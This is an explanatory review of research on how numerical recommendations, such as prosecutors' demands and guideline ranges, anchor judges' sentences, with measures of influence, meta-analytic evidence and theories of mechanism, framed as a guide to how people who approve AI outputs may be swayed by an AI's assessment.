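# How numerical recommendations anchor judges under time pressure, and what this predicts for people who approve AI outputs

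## What does it mean for a recommendation to anchor an expert?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. Researchers have studied the effect since the 1970s in house valuation, negotiation, medicine and law. Sentencing is well suited to studying it because a judge has to turn an account of a crime into a number of months, usually after reading or hearing several proposed numbers. People who check the work of AI systems are often in a similar position, because they see the machine's answer before they have formed a view. Evidence about judges may help predict what these people will do, but only if we can separate bias from the sensible use of advice.

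The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people for whom the wheel gave 10, and 45 among people for whom it gave 65. They had no good reason to move toward the wheel's number, since it had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

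An anchor is a number that a person sees before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment toward itself. Anchoring is the movement of a judgment toward an anchor by more than the anchor's information value justifies. Psychologists often use the word more loosely. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, applies it to any drift of a numeric judgment toward a standard that the person considered earlier. The two definitions agree when the number comes from a wheel of fortune, which carries no information, but they differ for a listing price, which tells a valuer something because sellers seldom pick prices at random. *Anchoring effect* describes a study by Northcraft and Neale in which estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet. The booklet listed the house at $65,900 for some agents and $83,900 for others, and their valuations moved toward the price they saw. Part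 of that movement was probably reasonable, but the study's design can't show how much. Most recommendations to judges, like listing prices, carry some information.

### How numbers reach a sentencing judge

In U.S. federal courts, a probation officer, who works for the court and neither side, interviews the defendant and checks the records soon after a guilty plea or verdict. The officer then writes a presentence report, which the judge reads before sentencing. The report describes the offence and the offender, and may propose a sentence. Under the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, the officer also calculates an offence level and a criminal history category and states the resulting guideline range, which is the lowest and highest sentence that an official table recommends for an offence and a criminal record.

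The U.S. Supreme Court case *Peugh v. United States* (2013), which involved bank fraud, shows how the arithmetic works. Under the 1998 guidelines, Marvin Peugh's fraud started at level 6. A loss above $2.5 million added 13 levels and perjury at trial added 2, for a total of 21. For a first offender, level 21 meant 37 to 46 months. By the time he was sentenced in 2010, the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, had raised the starting level to 7 and the addition for the loss to 18. The same conduct now came to level 27, which meant 70 to 87 months, and the judge sentenced him to 70.

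Both sides' lawyers see a draft of the report and may object to its facts or calculations. The officer answers the objections in an addendum, and the judge receives it with the report, according to the U.S. Courts' *Understanding the Presentence Process*. But under the Eastern District of Virginia's *Local Criminal Rule 32*, the officer's recommended sentence goes only to the court unless the court orders otherwise, so the lawyers may never get to argue against a figure that the judge has read.

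The prosecutor makes a demand more publicly, often as the last thing they say. Mussweiler and colleagues imagine a judge in a rape case who adjourns for lunch with a demand for 34 months still in mind and about an hour to decide.

Some courts also use a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or to fail on release. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*, drug and property offenders in Virginia can receive a Nonviolent Risk Assessment alongside the guideline recommendation. A separate tool, the Public Safety Assessment, concerns release before trial. Because risk scores are not in months, they may influence a sentence less than a demand for 34 months does. Mussweiler and colleagues report that a number about one dimension of an object, such as its height, has a weaker effect on estimates of another, such as its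 width, but their finding comes from general-knowledge questions and not from courts.

### Four reasons why a decision may match a recommendation

Judges often agree with their advisers. *Some Factors in Sentencing Policy* (Carter and Wilkins, 1967) reports that in fiscal year 1964, federal judges granted probation to 94 percent of the defendants for whom a probation officer had recommended it. The paper offers four possible explanations: judges trust the officer, who knows the defendant best; many cases are obvious; officers guess what the judge wants to hear; and officers and judges care about the same things. Two other possible explanations are anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment demonstrated seven years later, and legal pressure, which the paper had no reason to include because the federal sentencing guidelines did not yet exist.

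The number may have anchored the judge, meaning that it changed the sentence and that nothing the judge learned from it justifies the change.

The recommendation may instead carry information. A probation officer has talked to the defendant and checked their employment history, and a judge who gives weight to the officer's view is using that work. Even a partisan number can be informative. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues concede in their 2021 meta-analysis, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, that the sum a claimant demands may indicate how badly the claimant was hurt, which would give judges and jurors some reason to move toward it.

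The recommendation may also have had no influence, because judge and adviser reached the same answer from the same facts and values. Carter and Wilkins give the example of an armed bank robber who pistol-whips a teller and shoots at the police during the escape, for whom hardly anyone would propose probation. They also ranked 28 characteristics of 500 offenders by how strongly each was associated with the officers' recommendations, and again by how strongly each was associated with the judges' decisions. The two rankings correlated at .90. This is weaker evidence of shared values than it looks, because a judge who signed every recommendation unread would follow the officers' priorities and produce a correlation of about 1. And if an officer guesses what the judge wants and recommends that, the judge is influencing the officer.

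Finally, legal rules can make it easier for a judge to agree with a recommendation. Federal sentencing guidelines have been advisory since 2005. Since November 2025 the procedure has had two steps, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025). The judge calculates the range, then weighs the factors that Congress listed in statute. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Peugh* that a judge who miscalculates the advisory range commits a procedural error, and that a judge who goes outside it must give reasons, with stronger reasons for a larger gap. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable, but they may not presume that one outside it is unreasonable. The Court wrote that the guidelines "anchor" the judge's discretion, but it meant a deliberate legal constraint, which a judge can follow knowingly and without bias.

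Peugh's 70-month sentence fits all four accounts. The judge may have been unable to disregard the figure at the bottom of the range, or may have been persuaded by the Commission's tougher view of fraud. The judge may also have thought 70 months right for a fraud of that size whatever the table recommended, or may have preferred a sentence that was safe on appeal. We can't tell which account is right from this match between sentence and recommendation, or even from a thousand like it, as long as the facts support the recommendations, because all four accounts then predict agreement.

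The accounts make different predictions when the recommendation is random or wrong. A number from a wheel or a pair of dice carries no information, does not rest on the facts of the case and has no legal force. If a judge knows all this and still moves toward the number, anchoring is the only explanation left, which is why experimenters have tested arbitrary numbers on professional judges. The drawback is that real recommendations are not random, and a judge may treat a number from dice quite differently from one in an official report.

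Mistaken recommendations provide a more realistic test. Suppose a presentence report counts a conviction that belongs to somebody else. A judge working independently from the true facts has no reason to reproduce the mistake, so if the sentence reflects it, the recommendation had an influence. That influence does not prove bias. A judge who cannot detect the error, and whose probation officer is usually right, is sensible to follow the report. A miscalculated range also keeps its legal advantages until somebody notices the miscalculation. To establish anchoring, a researcher must also show that the law did not require the judge to move toward the recommendation, and that the judge either could have seen the error or moved further than the adviser's usual reliability warrants.

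### Three measures of influence

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out in 1995 to put anchoring on a common scale. One group answers with no anchor, which shows how estimates normally spread. Other people then see an anchor from the low end of that spread (the 15th percentile) or the high end (the 85th). The anchoring index is the gap between the typical answers of people shown a high and a low anchor, divided by the gap between the two anchors:

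anchoring index = (typical answer after high anchor − typical answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

The index compares groups. To follow one person, researchers ask for an answer before the advice and another after it. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

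weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value is negative when someone moves away from the advice and undefined when the advice equals their first estimate.

A weight above zero is not in itself a bias. If the errors of the two estimates are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate blend gives the advice this weight:

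justified weight = squared error of first estimate / (squared error of first estimate + squared error of advice)

with both squared errors averaged over many cases. For two equally good sources the answer is 0.5, the benchmark that Rosbach and colleagues also give for well-intentioned, independent advice. They add that people typically move only about 30 percent of the way. People who have already committed themselves to an answer thus seem, on average, to use advice too little, which is a useful check on the idea that experts simply swallow whatever number they see.

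Pass-through is the share of an error in a recommendation that reappears in the final decision:

pass-through = (decision after flawed recommendation − decision after correct one) / (flawed recommendation − correct one)

It suits real courts because it doesn't require a first estimate, and judges do not write down a sentence before they open the report. It does need a correct recommendation for comparison, which is possible for guideline arithmetic but not for the sentence itself, since there is no agreed right answer.

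An invented case shows how the measures differ. Four groups of judges read the same burglary file. Two of the groups first see a roll of dice, which gives 12 months in one group and 36 in the other. Their median sentences are 19 and 25 months, so the anchoring index is (25 − 19) / (36 − 12) = 0.25. The whole 6-month difference is anchoring, because the dice carry no information about the burglary.

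The third group sees a probation officer's proposal instead of dice. Its typical judge writes down 20 months, reads a proposal of 30, and settles on 24, so the weight of advice is (24 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.4. Whether that is too much depends on how reliable the officer's proposals are. If they are as reliable as the judge's first answers, the justified weight is 0.5 and the judge should have settled on 25. If the officer's errors are typically twice as large as the judge's, the squared errors are four times as large and the justified weight is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The judge should then have settled on 22, and the extra two months are anchoring.

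Suppose the officer proposed 30 months because he mistakenly counted another person's conviction, and would otherwise have proposed 25. The fourth group reads the corrected report and moves from 20 months to 23. Pass-through is (24 − 23) / (30 − 25) = 0.2, so the five-month error in the proposal added one month to the sentence. Pass-through is lower than the weight of advice here because these judges gave more weight to the corrected proposal, which was closer to their own view. If judges gave every proposal the same weight, pass-through would equal that weight.

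### Haste and the reviewer's task

Time pressure is a limit on the time available for one decision, as for the judge with the lunch hour. Cognitive load is mental work that competes with the judgment for attention, whether or not time is short, as when a judge has to keep several other defendants' records in mind. Caseload pressure is a large number of cases per decision-maker, which shortens the average time for each, though a busy judge can still spend an afternoon on a hard case by hurrying the easy ones. Evidence about one may not apply to the others. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order; the right answer is 40,320. But every student had the same five seconds, so the result doesn't show whether more time would have narrowed the gap.

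Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work is too much or too difficult for them to check unaided. A common idea is to have a second AI system read the first one's output and attach a score, a verdict or a list of faults. A reviewer, the person who approves, rejects, scores or corrects AI outputs, then decides with that assessment in view, much as a judge decides with a presentence report at hand. Rosbach and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in medicine. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. In both rounds, they did half of the images under a time limit. The researchers could then compare each final answer with the expert's first answer and the true value.

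Reviewers may also show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it as they would if it came from another source. Rosbach and colleagues measure it by counting the cases in which an expert dropped a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI. It overlaps with anchoring, which they treat as one facet of it, but either can occur alone. A reviewer who works through an AI's score line by line and still ends up too close to it is anchored despite the careful check. Automation bias can occur without a number, as when a reviewer approves an AI's verdict unread but would have read the same verdict from a colleague.

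## Do judges in experiments move toward numbers they should ignore?

Psychologists and law professors have studied this with vignettes, which are written descriptions of an invented case. Every participant reads the same case except for one number, such as the sentence the prosecutor demands. The experimenter assigns the versions at random, so a large enough gap between the groups' sentences has to come from the number.

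The best-known of these experiments come from Germany. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews them and describes the two cases that most of them used, a rape and a shoplifting. Legal experts helped write both cases. The files contained expert opinions, statements from the victim, the defendant and the witnesses, and the relevant passages of the penal code. Experienced judges who read identical files reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in the shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case. When judges disagree this much, an outside number could easily influence their decisions.

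### The German experiments

In 2001 Englich and Mussweiler gave the rape case to 19 trial judges. The judges were young and had about nine months' experience on average, according to InThinking, a revision site for students. The prosecutor demanded 34 months in one version and 2 months in the other, and the judges who read the higher demand gave longer sentences. That result alone doesn't show a bias, because a prosecutor has studied the case, and a demand for 2 months suggests that even the prosecution doesn't consider the crime very serious.

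Another study in the same series replaced the expert prosecutor with a non-expert. Judges with more than 15 years' experience on average read that a first-year computer science student, playing the prosecutor, had demanded either 34 or 12 months. Mussweiler and colleagues report that sentences were almost 8 months longer after the higher demand. The anchoring index is therefore about 8 / (34 − 12) = 0.36, which happens to match the figure for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

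The judges could still have assumed that the study's designers had given the student a sensible figure. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies designed to rule this out. In one, a journalist telephoned during a break in the rape trial and asked one group whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and the other group whether it would be higher or lower than three. In another, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience sentenced a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They read that the prosecutor's demand, either 3 or 9 months on probation, was random and reflected no legal expertise. In the last, junior lawyers sentenced the same shoplifter, but rolled dice to produce the prosecutor's demand and wrote it into the questionnaire themselves. The researchers had loaded the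 dice to give 3 or 9. In all three studies, the people who were given the higher number gave longer sentences.

Englich reports that 79 percent of the people who rolled the dice called the result irrelevant to their decision, which leaves about one in five who did not. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) regard the dice study as the only direct evidence that a transparently irrelevant number affects judges, but they suspect that such a strange task may have made participants take the study less seriously. They also mistakenly describe the people who rolled the dice as judges. The sitting judges were in the study where the instructions described the demand as random.

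*The Last Word in Court*, by the same German group (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005), found that speaking last, as the defence does in German trials, may hurt the defendant rather than help. The defence's recommendation moved toward the prosecutor's demand and then influenced the judge, so the demand affected the judge both directly and through the defence. Englich's review describes the demand's influence on defence lawyers as apparently outside their awareness, although a lawyer might also move toward the demand deliberately, because a far lower recommendation could look unserious. The review suggests that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

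To compare studies that used different cases and units, researchers divide the gap between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is Cohen's d. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated it for each of the German studies:

| Source of the number | Low and high number | Participants | d |
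|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 2 and 34 months | 19 junior judges | 1.58 |
| Student playing the prosecutor | 12 and 34 months | 16 experienced judges | 0.92 |
| Journalist | 1 and 3 years | 42 legal professionals | 0.83 |
| Prosecutor, with a number declared random | 3 and 9 months | 39 judges and prosecutors | 0.71 |
| Participant's own roll of loaded dice | 3 and 9 months | 52 junior lawyers | 0.80 |

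These effects are large, but they come from small groups, so they should be treated with caution. With 39 people in two equal groups, a difference must reach a d of about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true effect were 0.5, about two-thirds of studies this size would fail to detect it, and those that did detect it would overestimate it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are also very wide. For the demand declared random, the interval runs from just above 0 to about 1.4. For the 16 experienced judges, it runs from below 0 to above 2, so this study alone can't establish that experienced judges anchor at all.

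Most of these studies also share a procedural problem, because participants had to say whether the number was too high or too low before they gave a sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that no real judge has to do this, and that people may only be trying to stay consistent with their first answer. They cite an experiment that Englich published in 2005, in which a spectator shouted either that the defendant should get five years or that the court should set him free. They note that the effect could disappear when participants did not have to evaluate the number. The two effects that Bystranowski and colleagues list for this experiment, 0.92 and 0.16, fit that account. Across the legal studies they pooled, however, the comparison question made less difference. Studies that set a high anchor against a low one had an average d of 1.06 with the question and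 0.78 without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Studies that set an anchor against no anchor showed no gap.

### Sitting judges in North America

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich have tested larger groups of judges, usually at judicial conferences. Their early experiments had between 75 and 116 judges in each comparison and mostly used numbers that a judge has a legal reason to disregard. Rachlinski and colleagues summarise the results.

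In one experiment, federal magistrate judges set damages for a person whom a delivery truck had badly injured. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion was frivolous, and nearly all the judges rejected it. The judges who ruled on the motion awarded an average of $882,000, while those who had seen no motion awarded an average of $1,249,000.

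In a similar injury case, some judges learned from a settlement conference that the plaintiff would have accepted $175,000, and others learned that the plaintiff would accept nothing below $10 million. Both groups read a reminder that the rules of evidence forbid any use of such offers at trial. The low figure still reduced their awards, and the high one increased them.

Bankruptcy judges showed a similar effect when they set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan. Their materials included the Supreme Court's recent holding that the original rate was not a relevant consideration. Judges who learned that the original rate was 21 percent still set higher new rates than judges who did not.

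In one experiment, administrative law judges, who decide disputes within government agencies, set damages for the mental anguish of a woman whose supervisor had insulted her with racial slurs and fired her when she complained. In both versions of the case, she mentioned a similar one on a television court show. The judges' median award was $6,250 when she did not say how much the plaintiff on television had won, and $50,000 when she said it was $415,300.

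Whether the television award or the frivolous motion had the larger effect depends on the measure. The television award produced the larger proportional change, an eightfold increase in the median. But the motion moved judges further as a share of the distance between the unanchored figure and the anchor. It moved the average 31 percent of the way from $1,249,000 down to $75,000, while the television award moved the median 11 percent of the way from $6,250 to $415,300. Neither percentage is an anchoring index, which requires two anchors, because each study compared one anchor with no anchor.

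Rachlinski and colleagues admit that most of these numbers could have been informative. A defendant who files the motion may believe the case is worth little, and a plaintiff's settlement offer is good evidence of what the plaintiff thinks it is worth. A high interest rate suggests that an earlier lender saw a risky borrower. A judge who uses such a number breaks a rule but may end up closer to the right answer. These experiments show that judges find it hard to ignore a number when instructed to, but they are weaker evidence of anchoring.

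The 2015 studies tested whether details that carry no information influence judges. In the simplest one, 131 American judges, most of them from state courts, sentenced a man who had fatally stabbed another customer in a bar. Half had to give the sentence in years and the other half in months. The average was 9.7 years in the first group and 5.5 years in the second. A quarter of the judges who answered in years went above 12.5 years, but only one of the 60 who answered in months did.

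This result isn't strictly anchoring, because no one showed the judges a number, but it may help explain why anchors work on judges. The judges seem to have had a fairly clear sense of how serious the crime was but a much vaguer sense of how many months it deserved. Some American jurisdictions use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones, so the judges may have taken the unit as a sign of how serious the crime was. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt this, because the whole range of sentences shifted and every judge knows that manslaughter is serious. The judges also had less to guide them than a federal judge does, because they had no guideline range and were told to ignore the maximum sentence in their own jurisdiction.

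Another of the 2015 studies used a legal limit on damages. Canada caps awards for pain and suffering, and its judges know this, though the exact figure changes with inflation. The researchers gave 115 Canadian judges a car-accident case worth far less than the cap, which was then between $332,000 and $367,000, and told half of them the exact figure. The median award was $57,500 without the reminder and $85,000 with it. Nearly all of the effect came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap, where the median rose from $45,000 to $100,000. When the materials gave the figure without attributing it to either side, the median rose only from $55,000 to $60,000. The overall increase looks like anchoring, because the cap is unrelated to how badly the plaintiff was hurt, but the judges may have inferred that a defendant who mentions the cap is afraid of a large award.

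A companion test on 65 newly elected New York judges avoids this difficulty because both parties had agreed that a $750,000 cap applied. The median award was $100,000 among judges who did not hear of the cap and $250,000 among those who did.

The researchers also asked military judges, judges in Arizona and judges in the Netherlands to sentence two unrelated defendants, one for manslaughter and one for a lesser assault. Half of the judges saw the manslaughter first and half saw the assault first, and the sentences differed with the order. One defendant's sentence is no guide to what a stranger deserves for a different crime, so this comes closer than most of the other experiments to a clean test of whether judges are influenced by numbers they should ignore. However, the number came from the judge's own previous decision rather than from a recommendation.

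### When both sides name a number

Most of the experiments give the judge a single number, but a German judge hears one from each side. Imhoff and Nickolaus designed their study around this difference. They preregistered it, publishing their predictions and analysis plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

They asked 475 law students to sentence a man who had found his partner kissing someone in a bar and killed the other man with a blow from a bottle. The students read police, medical and witness reports, the defendant's statement and criminal record, both closing speeches and the relevant law. Nobody asked them whether the demands were too high or too low. The researchers varied the two demands and the order in which the students read them. The figures below are in months:

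| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The top two rows differ only in the prosecution's demand. When the prosecution speaks first, the anchoring index is (102.9 − 89.5) / (153 − 105) = 0.28. The bottom two rows differ only in the defence's demand, and the same calculation gives (102.9 − 84.7) / (75 − 27) = 0.38. The defence's number had at least as much influence as the prosecution's, so a low demand from the defence could offset a high one from the prosecution. The order of the speeches made no detectable difference.

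This doesn't necessarily contradict the German finding that the last word harms the defence, because Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed the defence's demand in advance. Their study shows that a judge doesn't give extra weight to whichever number comes first. It can't show whether a real defence lawyer would have made a higher demand than planned after listening to the prosecutor, which was the main claim of the 2005 experiments. Imhoff and Nickolaus think professional lawyers prepare too well for this to happen, but they did not test it.

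The students' sentences varied more when the prosecution's and defence's demands were further apart, even though the midpoint was the same. The standard deviation was between 14 and 21 months when the demands were 105 and 75 months, and between 28 and 31 months when they were 153 and 27. If every student had split the difference, the spread should not have increased, so it seems that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. If judges behave the same way, a defendant's sentence will depend more on who the judge is when the two sides are far apart.

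This is some of the strongest evidence that numbers from the parties influence sentences, because the groups were large, the case file was detailed and the analysis was fixed beforehand. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the demands came from legal professionals who knew the case, and Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that a judge might reasonably treat both demands as valid evidence of a fair sentence.

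### How large is the effect on average?

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger ones. The meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues covered 29 experiments on legal decisions, with 93 separate effects and 8,549 participants. Of these, 2,177 were legal professionals or law students, and the rest were laypeople, mostly acting as jurors. The average effect size (d) was 0.58 in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one.

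The second figure is larger partly because a high anchor pulls one group up and a low anchor pulls the other down, so the comparison adds the two movements together. Bystranowski and colleagues also suggest that people without an anchor think of their own numbers, which makes their answers vary more and reduces d.

Both averages are probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, and a small study finds an effect only when its result is large. Bystranowski and colleagues used a method called trim-and-fill to correct for this. In an unbiased literature, the results of small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If there are too few on the low side, the method adds mirror images of results on the high side and recalculates the average. It added 14 effects to each group of studies, and the averages fell to 0.40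 and 0.62. The correction is rough because such methods work badly when the true effect differs between studies, as it clearly does here, but both corrected averages are well above zero.

The legal results look much like those from other fields. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a general meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, reports an average of 0.825 across 2,601 effects, on a scale almost identical to d. The average remains large after a correction for publication bias. But Schley and Weingarten found evidence that the effect is weaker, or even absent, when the anchor is a random number.

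If random numbers have less influence than other numbers, part of an ordinary anchor's effect probably comes from what people learn from it, or think they learn. The two German studies with random demands found effects of 0.71 and 0.80, nearly as large as the average for anchors of all kinds. But they had only 39 and 52 participants, so these effects are probably larger than is typical.

The legal studies give only weak evidence on whether an anchor's relevance matters. In comparisons between an anchor and no anchor, the average d was 0.52 for irrelevant numbers, 0.57 for numbers from one of the parties, and 0.59 for numbers that the decision-maker had good reason to use. These differences could easily be due to chance. A direct test by Glöckner and Englich (2015) found a larger difference. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate that the gap between high and low anchors was 1.49 when the anchors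 were relevant and 0.74 when they were not. Imhoff and Nickolaus read the same research differently, as finding no anchoring at all from irrelevant numbers.

Comparing studies is a weak way to settle such questions, because studies with relevant anchors usually differ from those with irrelevant anchors in other ways too. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* makes this criticism of earlier meta-analyses, and its results are a reason to take it seriously. In its preregistered experiments on 1,968 people, more extreme anchors had stronger effects. In the legal meta-analysis, the largest effects came from mid-sized anchors, although the differences there were not significant.

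Another limitation of all these experiments is that nobody goes to prison or pays damages as a result. Imhoff and Nickolaus think that people work through a hypothetical case less carefully than a real one, and that this probably makes an anchor more powerful. Consistent with this, the general meta-analysis found weaker effects when participants had an incentive. Longer case files may also weaken the effect a little. In the legal studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, d was 0.55 for case summaries of under 1,000 words and 0.43 for longer ones. But it was 1.10 when participants watched or listened to a recording of a trial, which is the format closest to a real courtroom. These differences are not statistically significant either, and it's hard to tell from them whether a real trial would weaken or strengthen the effect.

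### Does expertise protect?

Legal training could help judges resist anchors. They know which facts the law treats as relevant, have practice in setting irrelevant ones aside, and remember sentences from similar cases, which gives them other numbers to start from. Bystranowski and colleagues therefore expected professionals to anchor less than laypeople, but the differences they found were small. The average d was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople when high anchors were compared with low ones, and 0.49 and 0.64 when anchors were compared with no anchor. Chance could easily produce either difference, and the professional group included law students, who may have little of the relevant expertise.

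Experience as a judge doesn't seem to weaken the effect much either. Mussweiler and colleagues report that the computer science student's demand influenced experienced judges and law students to similar degrees. According to Englich, the junior lawyers and experienced judges in the German studies gave equally biased answers, and differed only in that the judges felt much more certain of theirs. The American judges who sentenced in months or years had served for six months to 40 years, and their length of service made no significant difference to how much the unit affected their sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues do suggest that an expert's mood may matter less than a layperson's, but mood is only one of the things that can strengthen an anchor.

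The main contrary evidence is a master's thesis, *Role of the anchoring effect and narrative priming in sentencing decisions* (Wiltsie, 2021). It gave a sentencing vignette to 115 members of the public and 218 judges, many more judges than in any of the German studies. The public showed an anchoring effect, while the judges appeared less susceptible. But the thesis tested each group separately, which does not establish that the groups differ, because even a small difference between them can make the result statistically significant in one and not the other. Still, with 218 judges, an effect as large as those in the German studies should have been easy to detect.

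The vignettes may also put experts at a disadvantage. Judges who must ignore the local maximum sentence and have no guideline range or past cases to consult can't use much of what they know. In a real courtroom they can use that knowledge, but the number they hear comes from a probation officer, whose figures are usually sound, rather than from dice or a computer science student.

No later experiment repeats one of the German studies with the same case, the same anchors and new judges. Wiltsie's thesis tested the most similar group of people, and Imhoff and Nickolaus used the most similar kind of case. The claim that a plainly random number changes the sentences of practising judges therefore still rests mainly on 39 judges and prosecutors at one conference.

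## Why does a number pull a judgment, and does haste strengthen the pull?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why judges who hear a higher number tend to give a longer sentence, and these lead to different expectations about haste. If people anchor because they stop thinking too soon, a hurried judge should anchor more and extra time should reduce the effect. But extra time could strengthen the effect if people anchor because they think hard about the number.

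### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the number, adjust toward an answer they believe, and stop too early. Epley and Gilovich later described the adjustment as a loop. A judge who has just heard a demand for 34 months, for example, first asks whether 34 months is plausible for this crime. If it seems too long, the judge takes off a few months and asks again, until a number seems plausible. For most crimes a range of sentences seems plausible, so a judge who comes down from 34 months stops near the top of the range, and a judge who goes up from 2 months stops near the bottom.

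Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this loop into an equation:

adjustment = (t / pause, rounded down) × strength, if t < number × pause

adjustment = number × strength, if t ≥ number × pause

Here t is the time since the person started adjusting, pause is the time between steps, strength is the size of each step, and number is how many steps the person makes before stopping. Suppose a judge moves 2 months at a time, needs 5 seconds for each step and stops after five steps. Twelve seconds after hearing the demand for 34 months, the judge has made two steps and reached 30 months. After 25 seconds the judge stops at 24 months, and more time would not change the judgment.

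On this account, a hurried expert anchors more only if the deadline arrives before the last step. For the judge in the example, a 10-second limit would increase anchoring, but a 10-minute limit would not. An expert might also take the same steps faster, and then the deadline would have no effect. Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not specify whether a step takes microseconds or days, so a defender can explain away almost any failed test.

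Some direct evidence supports stepwise adjustment. Röseler and colleagues describe a study by Frech and others in which people in a price negotiation reported every step they took. They moved steadily away from the anchor, in smaller and smaller steps.

Mussweiler and colleagues object that a person has no reason to adjust from a number that already seems acceptable. They think the adjustment account works only for numbers that are clearly wrong, such as 0°C as a first guess at the freezing point of vodka. This seriously limits what the account can explain in courts, where most recommendations are plausible. If a judge finds 34 months acceptable, the account implies that the judge will adopt it, yet judges in the experiments usually ended up between the number and their own view.

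### Selective accessibility

Mussweiler and Strack proposed that anchors work by changing which facts come to mind, an account they call selective accessibility. A judge who wonders whether 34 months is right starts by looking for facts that would justify it, such as the victim's injuries or the expert's warning that the defendant may reoffend. Those facts then come to mind more easily when the judge chooses a sentence, so the sentence ends up close to the demand. A demand for 12 months would have led the same judge to think of mitigating facts. In both cases the judge's reasons would be true and relevant, which would make the bias hard for the judge to notice.

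Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment that tested for this change. Some participants said whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and others whether it cost more or less than 20,000. They then decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were words. People who had considered the high price were faster to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and people who had considered the low price were faster with names of cheaper cars. In another experiment, an anchor still influenced estimates a week later. That is hard to explain if the number just stays in short-term memory, because people see many other numbers in a week.

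This account can predict that a hurried expert anchors less, because someone who has only a moment to consider a recommendation has less time to collect facts that support it. But if a judge has weighed the prosecutor's demand throughout a long hearing and then has five minutes to decide, the supporting facts are already in mind, and the account gives no reason to expect the deadline to weaken their influence.

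In one experiment, Mussweiler and Strack put time pressure on the comparison with the anchor. People who had compared in a hurry were slower to give their own estimates afterwards. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* explains that this could be because the comparison activates information that people then use in the estimate. But the slower answers don't show that these people anchored less.

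More recent evidence has weakened the account, and Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified. They cite failures to replicate one of its key results, reported by Harris and colleagues in 2019, and a study in which Bahník found that anchors do not bring matching examples to mind.

### Scale distortion

Frederick and Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor changes how large other numbers seem without changing a person's view of the case. After a judge has thought about 34 months, 20 months seems short, so a judge who wants a moderately severe sentence picks a higher number to express the same opinion. This would be consistent with the behavior of the American judges who apparently took the same view of the crime but gave much longer sentences when sentencing in years than in months.

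The theory makes no direct prediction about haste. The distortion lasts until the person considers another number on the same scale, however long that takes. Haste might increase anchoring if it meant the judge saw fewer other numbers after the recommendation, but a slow judge who saw equally few would be affected in the same way.

Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the idea on 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, participants generated a random number from 1 to 1,000 on a simulated slot machine and said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller than that number. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so they answered twelve other questions on the same scale between seeing an object's number and estimating its size. Those questions should have overwritten any distortion, but the estimates were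 still about 234 metres higher for the largest possible anchor than for the smallest, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. The previous object's anchor had no clear effect.

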